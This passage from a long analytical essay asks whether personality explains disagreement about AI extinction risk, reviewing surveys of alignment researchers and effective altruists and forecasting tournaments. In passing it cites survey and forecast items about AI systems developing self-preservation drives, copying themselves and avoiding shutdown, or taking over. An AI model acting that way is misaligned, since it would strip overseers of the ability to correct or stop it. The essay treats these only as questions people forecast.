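Even that depends on two details missing from the write-up. The first is whether the forest was tested on people outside its training data. If it wasn't, the result means little, because a forest can fit data from 125 people almost perfectly. The second is how chance was defined. If 64% of people support a pause, a forest that is right 58% of the time beats a coin toss but does worse than always guessing "supports".

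### Why the liberty score doesn't settle much

Berg and colleagues found that the forest relied most on the liberty score to predict responses to the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development". It relied most on self-control to predict how much promise people saw in controlling AI, a category that covers work on deception, model edits and goal robustness.

Importance usually means how much a trait helps to sort people. Whenever a tree splits on liberty, the computer records how much more uniform the two new groups are than the old one, and it adds up these gains over all the trees. The total doesn't show whether people with high liberty scores are more or less likely to support a pause. If 75% of people with high scores and 55% of people with low scores support one, liberty gets the same importance as it would with the percentages swapped, as long as the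 groups are of equal size. Liberty would also get high importance if people at both extremes opposed a pause and people in the middle supported it.

The result doesn't show that researchers who value liberty oppose a pause, though most readers will assume they do, and that is my guess too. One forum commenter thought that valuing liberty explained why so many alignment researchers don't support a pause. Berg replied that most of the sample did support a pause, and added that liberty "generally mediates" their willingness to support one. Mediation would mean that something affects how much researchers value liberty, which in turn affects their view of a pause. A forest model fitted to answers from a single questionnaire can't establish that causal claim.

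The forest could also rank only its inputs, which Berg describes as personality, values and moral foundations. The questionnaire also asked about political identity, but Berg doesn't list it among the inputs. If libertarians both score high on liberty and dislike pauses, liberty would rank first because it stands in for politics. Some trait also has to rank first, even if it is only slightly more important than the rest. With 13 traits, the average share of importance is about 8%, so the top trait could have 10%, slightly above average, or 40%, about five times the average.

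The self-control result looks to me like a coincidence of wording. Being able to resist temptation has no obvious connection with thinking that model edits are a promising research area, apart from the word "control". When a study tests a dozen traits as predictors of many opinions, a few of the strongest pairings will look meaningful by chance.

The pause statement also has a problem, which the same commenter raised. It covers pausing "or" dramatically slowing, so someone who wants a modest international slowdown and someone who wants every laboratory shut tomorrow give the same answer. Berg replied that the aim was to find out whether researchers accept the current pace of progress. The wording is fine for that purpose but less suitable for studying liberty. A person who values freedom might welcome a voluntary slowdown and oppose a compulsory one, and the statement doesn't specify who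 would do the slowing. Berg and colleagues suggest asking about a government-enforced pause next.

A simple correlation between liberty and support for a pause, reported with its sign and margin of error, would be more informative than the importance ranking, and so would the same correlation among progressives only.

### Patience, theory and optimism

AE Studio did report one ordinary correlation, which involved respondents' discount rates. The researchers estimated each person's rate, k, from choices between smaller sums of money now and larger sums later. In the usual formula, an amount A that arrives after D days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. Someone indifferent between $50 now and $80 in 30 days has a k of 0.02, and a more patient person has a lower k. More than 70% of alignment researchers had extremely low rates.

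Researchers with higher discount rates saw slightly more promise in theoretical alignment work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03). Berg and colleagues suggest that people who discount the future feel less urgency about alignment, and so are happier to back work that won't produce results soon. I find the opposite prediction just as natural, since impatient people should be less keen on work that takes so long. The correlation therefore isn't much evidence for their explanation.

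The correlation is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.35 in a sample of 125 people. Most respondents had nearly the same discount rate, so a few impatient people may account for the correlation. The researchers also don't report how many other pairs of traits and opinions they checked, so it may be a chance result of running many tests.

People who lead or help lead alignment organisations made up 18% of the sample (about 22 people), and a group of them scored extremely high on optimism. The items asked about general outlook, such as having a "glass-half-full" mentality, so these leaders could still think that AI will probably go badly. Founding an organisation to solve a problem that may be unsolvable takes some optimism, and pessimists may never start one or may give up early. The result therefore links optimism to leading an organisation, but the write-up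 doesn't address whether optimistic leaders give lower probabilities of catastrophe than other researchers.

### The dispute over who answered

Several readers doubted that the respondents were typical alignment researchers. One, who had quit the questionnaire partway through, expected it to attract junior people with time to spare and thought an unfamiliar for-profit company would put off many others.

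Williams, who did complete the survey, had a more specific worry. Someone had promoted the survey in the online chat of AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money at the time. Williams filled it in largely to earn the camp $40 and wasn't sure of qualifying as an alignment researcher. Alignment researchers directed 37 of their 93 donations to AI Safety Camp, more than to any other organisation.

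Berg replied that only 7 of 124 respondents reported being involved with the camp, and that its well-known need for funds could explain the donations. About 80% of the sample had some funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year. The respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The funding figure is better evidence than the list of employers, because one respondent was enough to put an organisation on the list. The sample probably consists mostly of people who work on alignment, with more newcomers than a list of the field's best-known researchers would have.

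The mix of newcomers and established researchers matters because their views differ. Williams found in the public data that around 55% of those who had published a paper supported a pause, against around 75% of those who hadn't. If the groups are about equal in size, which would fit the overall level of support, the margin of error on this 20-point gap is about 16 points either way. The personality answers didn't seem to differ between the two groups. This was a quick look by one reader, but it suggests that something connected with experience is related to support for a pause and that the Big Five don't account for it. Published researchers may know more, have more to lose from a pause, or have joined when the field held different views.

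A skewed sample can also distort the links between traits and views. Suppose some people took part because they feel strongly that AI should slow down, and others because they are conscientious about completing surveys. Among the respondents, less conscientious people would then be more likely to support a pause, even if conscientiousness and support for a pause were unrelated in the field as a whole.

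The survey of effective altruists met a similar objection. AE Studio found that its respondents considered global health and animal welfare more promising causes than AI risk. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, responded in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* that several hundred people employed at effective altruist organisations or doing direct work had put AI risk and biosecurity first. Berg pointed out that AE Studio asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asked how many resources it should get. Someone who considers every cause promising still can't give them all top priority. This explains some of the gap, but probably not the reversed order. AE Studio's 250 respondents may also be unusual for the movement.

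### Personality and causes in the 2018 EA Survey

AE Studio reported its prediction exercise only for alignment researchers. For effective altruists, the evidence on traits and positions comes from the 2018 EA Survey. *Correlations between cause prioritization and the big five personality traits* (Elizabeth E., 2020) used answers from nearly 1,200 people who rated 11 causes, from "should be the top priority" to "no resources". The causes included AI safety, nuclear security, climate change, global poverty and animal welfare.

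For each cause, Elizabeth E. compared the average Big Five trait scores of people who called it the top priority with those of people who would give it nothing. This required 55 t-tests, which measure whether the gap between two averages is larger than the spread of scores within the groups would normally produce. Ten had p-values below 0.05. The smallest, 0.009, was for conscientiousness, which was higher among people who put climate change first than among people who would give it nothing.

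Elizabeth E. wrote down three predictions beforehand, and all of them failed. One was that people who prioritised AI safety would score higher on openness. Others in the movement have since wondered whether effective altruists worry about AI because they are unusually open to ideas, and this is one of the few direct tests. The result counts against the idea a little, although the test included only people at the two extremes and measured openness with just two items.

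If no trait were related to any cause, about 2.75 of the 55 tests should still have come out below 0.05. Ten did, so Elizabeth E. argued that most of those results must be real. A commenter calculated a 0.04% chance of getting ten or more by luck. That figure assumes that the tests are independent, and they aren't, because the same people appear in many of the comparisons and the traits are correlated with one another. If the people who would give nothing to mental health happen to be unusual, several traits will differ at once. Six of the ten results came from just two of the 11 causes, mental health and improving rationality, with three each.

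The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure deals with a more useful question: which of the individual results can be trusted? It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the accepted results below a chosen level, here 5%. It works as follows:

1. Sort the 55 p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the k-th smallest a threshold of k × 0.05/55, or about 0.0009 × k.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold, and accept that result and every smaller one.

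None of the 55 results passes its significance threshold. The smallest p-value is 0.009, ten times the 0.0009 it would have to be below to pass on its own. The threshold rises for each larger p-value, but not by enough. The tenth smallest is close to 0.05 and would have to be below 0.0091. The remaining 45 are all above 0.05, the highest threshold.

Personality may still be related to the causes people support. At an expected false-positive share of about 20%, seven or eight of the 55 results pass, and most of them might be real. But nobody can tell which ones are, and the comparisons don't adjust for sex or age. Moss noted that women in the survey were much more supportive of work on climate change and that women tend to score higher on conscientiousness. These sex differences alone could produce the strongest of the 55 results. Elizabeth E. later added a note to the analysis, describing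 its claims as true but trivial and saying it was written largely for fun and practice.

### The full range of answers

Comparing the two extremes also discards most of the data, since few people choose "top priority" or "no resources" for a given cause. Moss earlier compared the Big Five with the full range of answers, treated as an ordered scale, and found mostly null results. One reason may be that the ten-item questionnaire often has low reliability.

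Rethink Priorities published a fuller analysis of the 2018 data in 2024, after AE Studio's results revived interest in the subject. The researchers averaged the priority each person gave to AI, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks, then subtracted the average priority that person gave to global poverty and mental health. A high score means someone favours causes concerned with the long-term future. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and used the Holm correction, which is stricter than Benjamini-Hochberg because it limits the chance of even one false positive.

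No Big Five trait passed the test. The clearest link was with perspective taking, the habit of imagining oneself in another person's place. People who reported more of it slightly favoured poverty and mental health as causes. The link was weak, and Moss thought that few or none of these associations matter in practice, though it makes some sense that imagining another person's situation would favour people who exist now over people who may exist in a thousand years.

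With about 1,500 respondents, the 2018 survey would very likely have detected a correlation of 0.10. Even if noise in the ten-item scale halves the measured correlation, a true correlation of 0.20 or more between a Big Five trait and this score is unlikely. On this narrower question, the survey is better evidence than the AE Studio forest because its sample is 12 times larger and the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Its personality section didn't include moral foundations, though, and prioritizing AI safety isn't the same as giving a high estimate of catastrophe or supporting a pause.

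Traits seem to predict who joins these communities better than they predict members' positions. The 2018 respondents averaged 4.35 out of 5 on need for cognition, the enjoyment of thinking, and the highest possible answer was the most common one on every item. A comparison of 536 people, made up of people who have pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities and others from the same countries, also found higher need for cognition among the pledgers, and more actively open-minded thinking (abstract in *Other data*). This pattern fits the idea that people join a community out of curiosity and then adopt its opinions, but range restriction would produce it too.

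### Newer surveys

These results describe people who answered in 2018 and early 2024. The EA Survey later dropped its personality questions for lack of space, and nobody seems to have repeated AE Studio's analysis. The *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) drew on an overlapping community, and a future edition could conveniently combine a full-length personality scale with questions about extinction and an AI pause.

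*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* provides the most recent figures on what specialists believe, based on answers from 59 people in February 2026. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular cluster of views, which the critic thought represented perhaps 30% of thinking on the subject. Such selection would also weaken any test of whether temperament predicts positions, because it excludes many of the people whose disagreement a trait might have predicted.

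## Does personality explain why forecasters disagree about extinction risk?

The alignment researchers and effective altruists in those surveys shared much of their outlook. Forecasting researchers have instead brought together people whose estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction differ more than a hundredfold, and had them argue for weeks or months. None of these researchers measured personality, but they tested several rival explanations for the disagreement and noticed that the two sides behaved differently in ways that might reflect personality.

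### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were specialists in the risks it covered, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Others were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Participants forecast events over the next few years and the rest of the century, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade one another.

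AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. A catastrophe was defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

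Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. People who methodically revise their probabilities in light of evidence and pool what they know should move closer together. Karger and colleagues favour the explanation that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, and did so more freely when no result would embarrass them for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be.

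This result counts against the simplest personality explanation, because a general taste for dramatic predictions should have affected the short-range forecasts too. Temperament might still influence forecasts mainly where there is no feedback to correct them. Differences in skill don't obviously explain the gap. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate on near-term questions.

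### Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants

Some readers of the results thought the superforecasters had never properly absorbed the case for AI risk, and others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore organised an eight-week adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together under moderators to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

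The 11 "skeptics" had all put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the researchers or other participants with their reasoning and willingness to collaborate. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the chance above 10%. The search for these participants began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

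The skeptics prepared by reading the *Most Important Century* essays by Holden Karnofsky, who argues that AI could transform the world within decades. Both groups then debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's position and looked for "cruxes", short-term questions whose answers would change their long-term forecasts. The participants and researchers proposed about 250 cruxes. The researchers turned 33 of them into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions.

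The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps either annual world output below $1 trillion or the population below one million for at least a million years.

| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
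| Skeptics, end | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The medians moved slightly closer together, mostly for reasons other than the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public had taken AI more seriously in the weeks after GPT-4 came out than they had expected. Another shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that doesn't meet the definition, so the lower forecast didn't reflect much more optimism. The skeptics moved in both directions. Forecasts varied a good deal within each group, and by the end the most worried skeptic (2%) and the least worried concerned participant (2.4%) almost agreed.

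### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the explanation that the two sides simply misunderstood each other. Any misunderstanding should have eased over the eight-week project. In a survey at the end, members of each group listed the best arguments for both sides, and their versions of the opposing case mostly matched what the opponents had written. One notable exception was that the skeptics left out the concerned participants' argument that survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics were more likely to credit the other side with arguing for caution because even an unlikely disaster deserves preparation. That is an argument about stakes, whereas the concerned participants were mainly arguing that disaster was likely.

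Different expectations about the next few years explained little. One of the best cruxes was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with a skeptic they call Blake, who started at 0.20%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who started at 22.9%:

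- If the answer is yes, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap between them would grow to about 30 percentage points.
- If the answer is no, Blake would stay at about 0.20% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, so the gap would shrink to about 19 points.

Blake gave a 15% chance of a yes and Yael gave 31.5%, which the researchers combined into about 22%. Weighting the outcomes by these chances makes the expected gap about one point smaller than the original 22.7 points. The crux reduces disagreement mainly because Yael would be reassured if the answer were no.

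Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A person's current probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. As a result, a skeptic who would take a warning sign very seriously will still seem to barely move on average. The median skeptic would have gone from 0.1% to 1% after a yes on the METR question, but gave a yes only a 1% chance.

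Expectations about the more distant future explained much more. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the median skeptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant in 2045. The groups nearly agreed on the chance of a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and very low well-being, over the next thousand years (30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned).

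Their answers about particular outcomes by 2100 are useful for thinking about temperament:

| Outcome by 2100 | Skeptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes human extinction | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI unintentionally causes human extinction | 0.01% | 3% |
| People use AI to cause human extinction | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| Human misuse of AI causes a large drop in well-being | 4% | 2% |

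The concerned participants' forecast is 600 times the skeptics' for intentional extinction by AI and about 17 times for extinction through misuse, but half the skeptics' for a large drop in well-being. If the concerned participants were just more anxious or gloomy, they should have given higher probabilities to everything on this list. Specific beliefs about the goals AI systems will have, and about whether those systems could kill everyone, do predict this pattern.

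Finally, Rosenberg and colleagues considered deeper differences in worldview. The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived on their continents. Both groups seem to have kept these starting points throughout the exercise. Temperament may partly explain them, but people also learn such habits from their training and colleagues. Ruling out misunderstanding as the cause of a disagreement doesn't show that personality caused it.

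Responses to the crux about expert opinion suggest how much colleagues influence forecasters. The researchers asked what would happen if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own probability of catastrophe by 2030. This was among the most informative questions for the concerned group, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't have changed their forecasts at all. One explained that the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so a change in their views might not be a reason to follow them. The question of whether forecasters' own peers would change their views was highly informative for both groups. Rosenberg and colleagues think that people mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, and they consider simple deference a less likely explanation.

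### Deadlines, emails and working hours

The study's organisers, in their summary for the Forecasting Research Institute, suggested two possible personality differences for future research. They had noticed that skeptics spent more time on each question, were more likely to finish tasks by the requested deadline, and communicated a lot by email, so they thought skeptics might be more conscientious. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned participants might be higher in openness to experience.

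The difference in working hours has a more ordinary explanation than conscientiousness. The organisers asked everyone to work between three and ten hours a week and paid by the hour for up to ten. Over eight weeks, the paid maximum was 80 hours, which was also the skeptics' median. The concerned participants' median of 31 hours was within the requested range. Skeptics also had additional suggested reading, and most of them attended three one-hour sessions with outside experts, though they generally chose to spend longer on their forecasts too. The concerned participants included AI safety researchers, who may have had less time to spare because their field had suddenly become busy. That last point is a guess, but no more speculative than the conscientiousness explanation.

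Recruitment could also have produced the difference. The skeptics had already taken part in a tournament that lasted months, and the organisers picked those who had written good explanations and worked well with others. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, who earn that title through sustained work on many questions. The concerned participants were mostly recommended for their ability to present one side of the debate. Choosing people this way would probably produce a skeptical group that was better at meeting deadlines, even if conscientiousness had no connection with beliefs about AI.

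A fairer test would compare participants within the 2022 tournament, since those with high and low forecasts all took part under the same rules. If the participants who expected extinction also submitted their forecasts later than others in the same profession, the personality explanation would deserve more attention. Even then, meeting deadlines reflects only one narrow part of conscientiousness, and people can miss them because they are busy.

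The reviewers' guess about openness wasn't based on anything the participants did. It resembles Elizabeth E.'s failed prediction that effective altruists who prioritised AI safety would be more open. Participants in both groups were also probably quite open to ideas, since they had agreed to spend weeks discussing the end of humanity with strangers. A full personality questionnaire would have helped only a little. With 11 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a personality trait only if it is at least about 1.25 standard deviations, which would be very large.

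### How much could one trait account for?

A rough calculation puts a limit on how much of the gap a single trait is likely to explain. It works better in log-odds than in percentages. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), so adding a fixed amount to it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The skeptics' final median of 0.12% is −6.7 in log-odds, and the concerned group's 20% is −1.4. The difference of about 5.3 means that the concerned group's odds were about 200 times higher.

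Suppose a trait correlates at 0.2 with forecasts, and forecasts among informed people have a standard deviation of 2 log-odds. Someone one standard deviation higher on the trait will then, on average, have a forecast that is 0.2 standard deviations higher. If the two groups differ by one standard deviation on the trait, the trait accounts for

0.2 × 2 × 1 = 0.4 log-odds

of the 5.3, or about 7.5%. Removing a difference of that size would raise the skeptics' median from 0.12% to about 0.18%.

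All three inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for these groups. The standard deviation could well be higher than 2, because the highest and lowest skeptics finished almost 10 log-odds apart, nearly twice the distance between the two groups' medians. With a standard deviation of 3, the trait would account for 0.6 log-odds. With a standard deviation of 2, a correlation of 0.5 and a group difference of two standard deviations would give 2 log-odds, a little over a third of the gap. Five unrelated traits that each contributed 0.4 in the same direction would also give 2. Personality as a whole could therefore matter quite a lot, but only if several weak links acted in the same direction or one link was much stronger than psychologists usually find.

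The calculation also shows why a personality difference between these groups would be easy to overinterpret. Range restriction makes correlations look too small in earlier studies of specialists, whereas choosing people from opposite ends of a debate makes them look too large. If the organisers had selected people only for their forecasts, a correlation of 0.2 would make the two groups differ by about half a standard deviation on the trait (5.3 ÷ 2 × 0.2). An observer might notice that difference in people's emails and conclude that it explained the dispute, but by the same formula it would account for only about 0.2 of the 5.3 log-odds.

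The correlation in the formula must also be measured across superforecasters and safety researchers together. A correlation measured among safety researchers alone would miss most of any effect a trait has by drawing people into the field.

### Trust in long arguments

Rosenberg and colleagues report another difference that may reflect a habit of mind. The concerned participants were more willing to give weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the skeptics doubted that such arguments help much in forecasting and wanted real-world demonstrations.

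This difference could produce very large disagreements. Suppose extinction requires six things to happen, such as someone building a superhuman system, that system having harmful goals, and human defences failing. Someone who gives each step a 76% chance, assuming the earlier steps have happened, ends up with a 19% chance of extinction, while someone who gives each step 33% ends up with 0.13%. Those results are close to the two groups' final medians, yet neither person thinks any step is certain or absurdly unlikely. A general inclination to trust arguments could therefore affect a person's estimate of extinction risk more than it affects any one judgment. The inclination would still have to be strong to explain the gap between the groups, because their medians differ by a factor of about 170, and raising every step from 50% to 60% only triples the result, from 1.6% to 4.7%.

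Distrust of complicated arguments can also raise a forecaster's estimate of the risk. The concerned participants argued that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right, and someone who agrees and distrusts long chains of requirements will be more pessimistic. Both sides used the number of steps as an argument against the other side's expected outcome, so they differed partly in which outcome they treated as the default, and a trait such as scepticism about complicated arguments doesn't settle that.

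A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary offered an explanation that does not depend on differences in disposition. AI has never driven humanity extinct, so a skeptic can simply point to history. Anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why, which usually takes several steps. On this account, people rely on theory because of the position they are defending, and the same people might dismiss a long theoretical argument for, say, an imminent collapse of the world economy.

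Another commenter accepted this but didn't think it helped the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. They wondered whether academic philosophy makes people more cautious, since philosophers see many plausible arguments fail to convince their colleagues, while LessWrong readers see arguments win broad agreement. If so, people would learn from their community how much to trust arguments. The commenter also acknowledged that LessWrong users might agree just because they have similar personalities.

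To find out whether this trust is a disposition, researchers would have to test whether it extends beyond AI. They could give people multi-step arguments about economics, medicine and history, some with alarming conclusions and some with reassuring ones. If the people who found the alarming AI argument persuasive also found these persuasive, and still did a year later, their trust would be something like a trait. If they accepted only the arguments that supported what they already believed, motivated reasoning would be a better description. The adversarial collaboration's organisers suggested studying whether the difference carries over to other debates, and whether training or personality predicts it. The two groups did differ in how much they trusted long arguments about AI, but there isn't yet enough evidence to call that a difference in temperament.

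### Changes of mind in the expert panel

If stable traits determined people's views of AI, those views should be stable too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced a survey that makes it possible to check this by regularly questioning the same people. They include 339 experts, among them computer scientists and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public.

In the summer of 2025 the panelists forecast how important AI would be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the statistician and writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each panelist divided their probability among the levels, and their expected level is the average of the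 levels weighted by those probabilities.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panelists' answers when they were asked the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. The superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

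Stable traits can't by themselves explain these shifts, because the superforecasters didn't become more open or less conscientious in nine months. The most obvious changes in that time were in AI itself and in what people around them thought of it. The gap between experts and superforecasters also fell by about half, from 0.36 levels to 0.17, whereas eight weeks of structured argument in the adversarial collaboration had barely brought the two sides closer. The comparison isn't exact, since people can agree that AI will be as important as electricity and still disagree about extinction, but it suggests that forecasters change their minds more in response to events than to opponents' arguments.

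About 74% of individuals gave a forecast within one point of their earlier one, while 15% moved up and 11% moved down by more than a point. This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the groups' averages all lie between 7 and 8.1, so a band of one point in either direction covers much of the range that panelists seriously consider. Someone who went from 7.2 to 8.1 would count as stable despite changing their mind about whether AI is more like credit cards or electricity.

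The people whose estimates fell by more than a point had lived through the same nine months as those whose estimates rose. In a group of 264, the percentages correspond to about 40 people moving up and 29 moving down, a split that chance could easily produce. Some of these people probably just answered an unfamiliar question differently the second time. Others may have interpreted the same news in opposite ways, and temperament could play a part. The panel is well suited to testing this because its members already give repeated forecasts and would need to complete a personality questionnaire only once.

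The next two waves didn't repeat the question about AI's overall importance. In the second, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, from June and July 2026, panelists forecast benefits such as longer lives. The first, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), is more relevant to extinction. Superforecasters gave a median 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and experts gave 62%. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about this smaller kind of disaster, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are calmer people.

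In the same wave, forecasts differed widely depending on how fast experts were told to assume AI would advance. Panelists estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. These figures are 1.7 log-odds apart, more than four times the 0.4 that the illustrative trait accounted for. The same experts gave both estimates, so the gap doesn't reflect a difference in personality, though temperament may still affect how likely a person thinks rapid progress is.

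## What else predicts AI experts' concern about catastrophe?

AI experts differ in what they have read, where they work and whom they work with, and any of these could explain their disagreements as well as temperament could. Researchers have surveyed thousands of AI experts about such differences, but without giving them a Big Five questionnaire. The surveys therefore show how strongly these other factors predict experts' views, but not how much temperament would explain beyond them.

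### AI as a tool and AI as an agent

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or work experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

Field found two clusters of belief, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which advanced AI is an uncontrollable agent. In the first cluster, people who agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own also tend to agree that we can just turn off a misbehaving AI and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also tend to want AGI sooner. In the second, people who expect AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tend to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

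These clusters are patterns of correlation, and individuals don't divide neatly between them. Of those surveyed, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

Average agreement differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
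| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

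The three groups gave similar answers about whether AIs will develop a drive for self-preservation. They disagreed much more about how close AGI is, whether existing methods can produce it and whether an off switch would work. Field defined AGI as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

Some of these averages are based on very few people. The safety researchers' figures are all multiples of one seventh, so they probably come from seven people, and the industry figures are consistent with a group of 14. Field recruited most of the safety researchers through a single fellowship programme.

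The link between profession and concern also has several possible explanations. People who work in AI safety have read the arguments, earn their living from the problem and spend their days with colleagues who take it seriously. They may also have chosen the job because they were already worried. Field didn't ask respondents about their colleagues or the views they held before entering the profession, so the survey can't separate the influence of peers from that of knowledge or prior belief.

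### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Another was "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. About 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and the same was true of 58% for scalable oversight.

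Experts who knew AI safety terms were more concerned. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated negatively (-0.23) with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

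A correlation of -0.23 means the two measures share about 5% of their variation, and with 111 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.40 to -0.05. The safety researchers could account for most of this correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample and scored roughly 1.4 standard deviations below everyone else on the "overstated" statement. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term, which is a guess, they would produce a correlation of about -0.17 (0.09 × 0.91 × 1.4 × 1.5), even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within every profession.

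The direction of causation is also unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence might persuade people that AI is dangerous, but people who already find AI frightening have more reason to read about it than people who think AI risk is science fiction. Temperament could also influence familiarity, if curious or anxious people are more likely to read about such ideas.

In a small experiment within Field's survey, each participant read one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a vivid warning had much the same effect as the magazine article.

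This is only weak evidence that reading doesn't matter. Only 87 people continued past the passages, about 22 per passage. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which here is one point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but five minutes of reading is very little compared with the years a safety researcher spends on the subject.

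### An hour at Harvard

A longer session changed its audience's views more. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled people at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a conversation of about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions.

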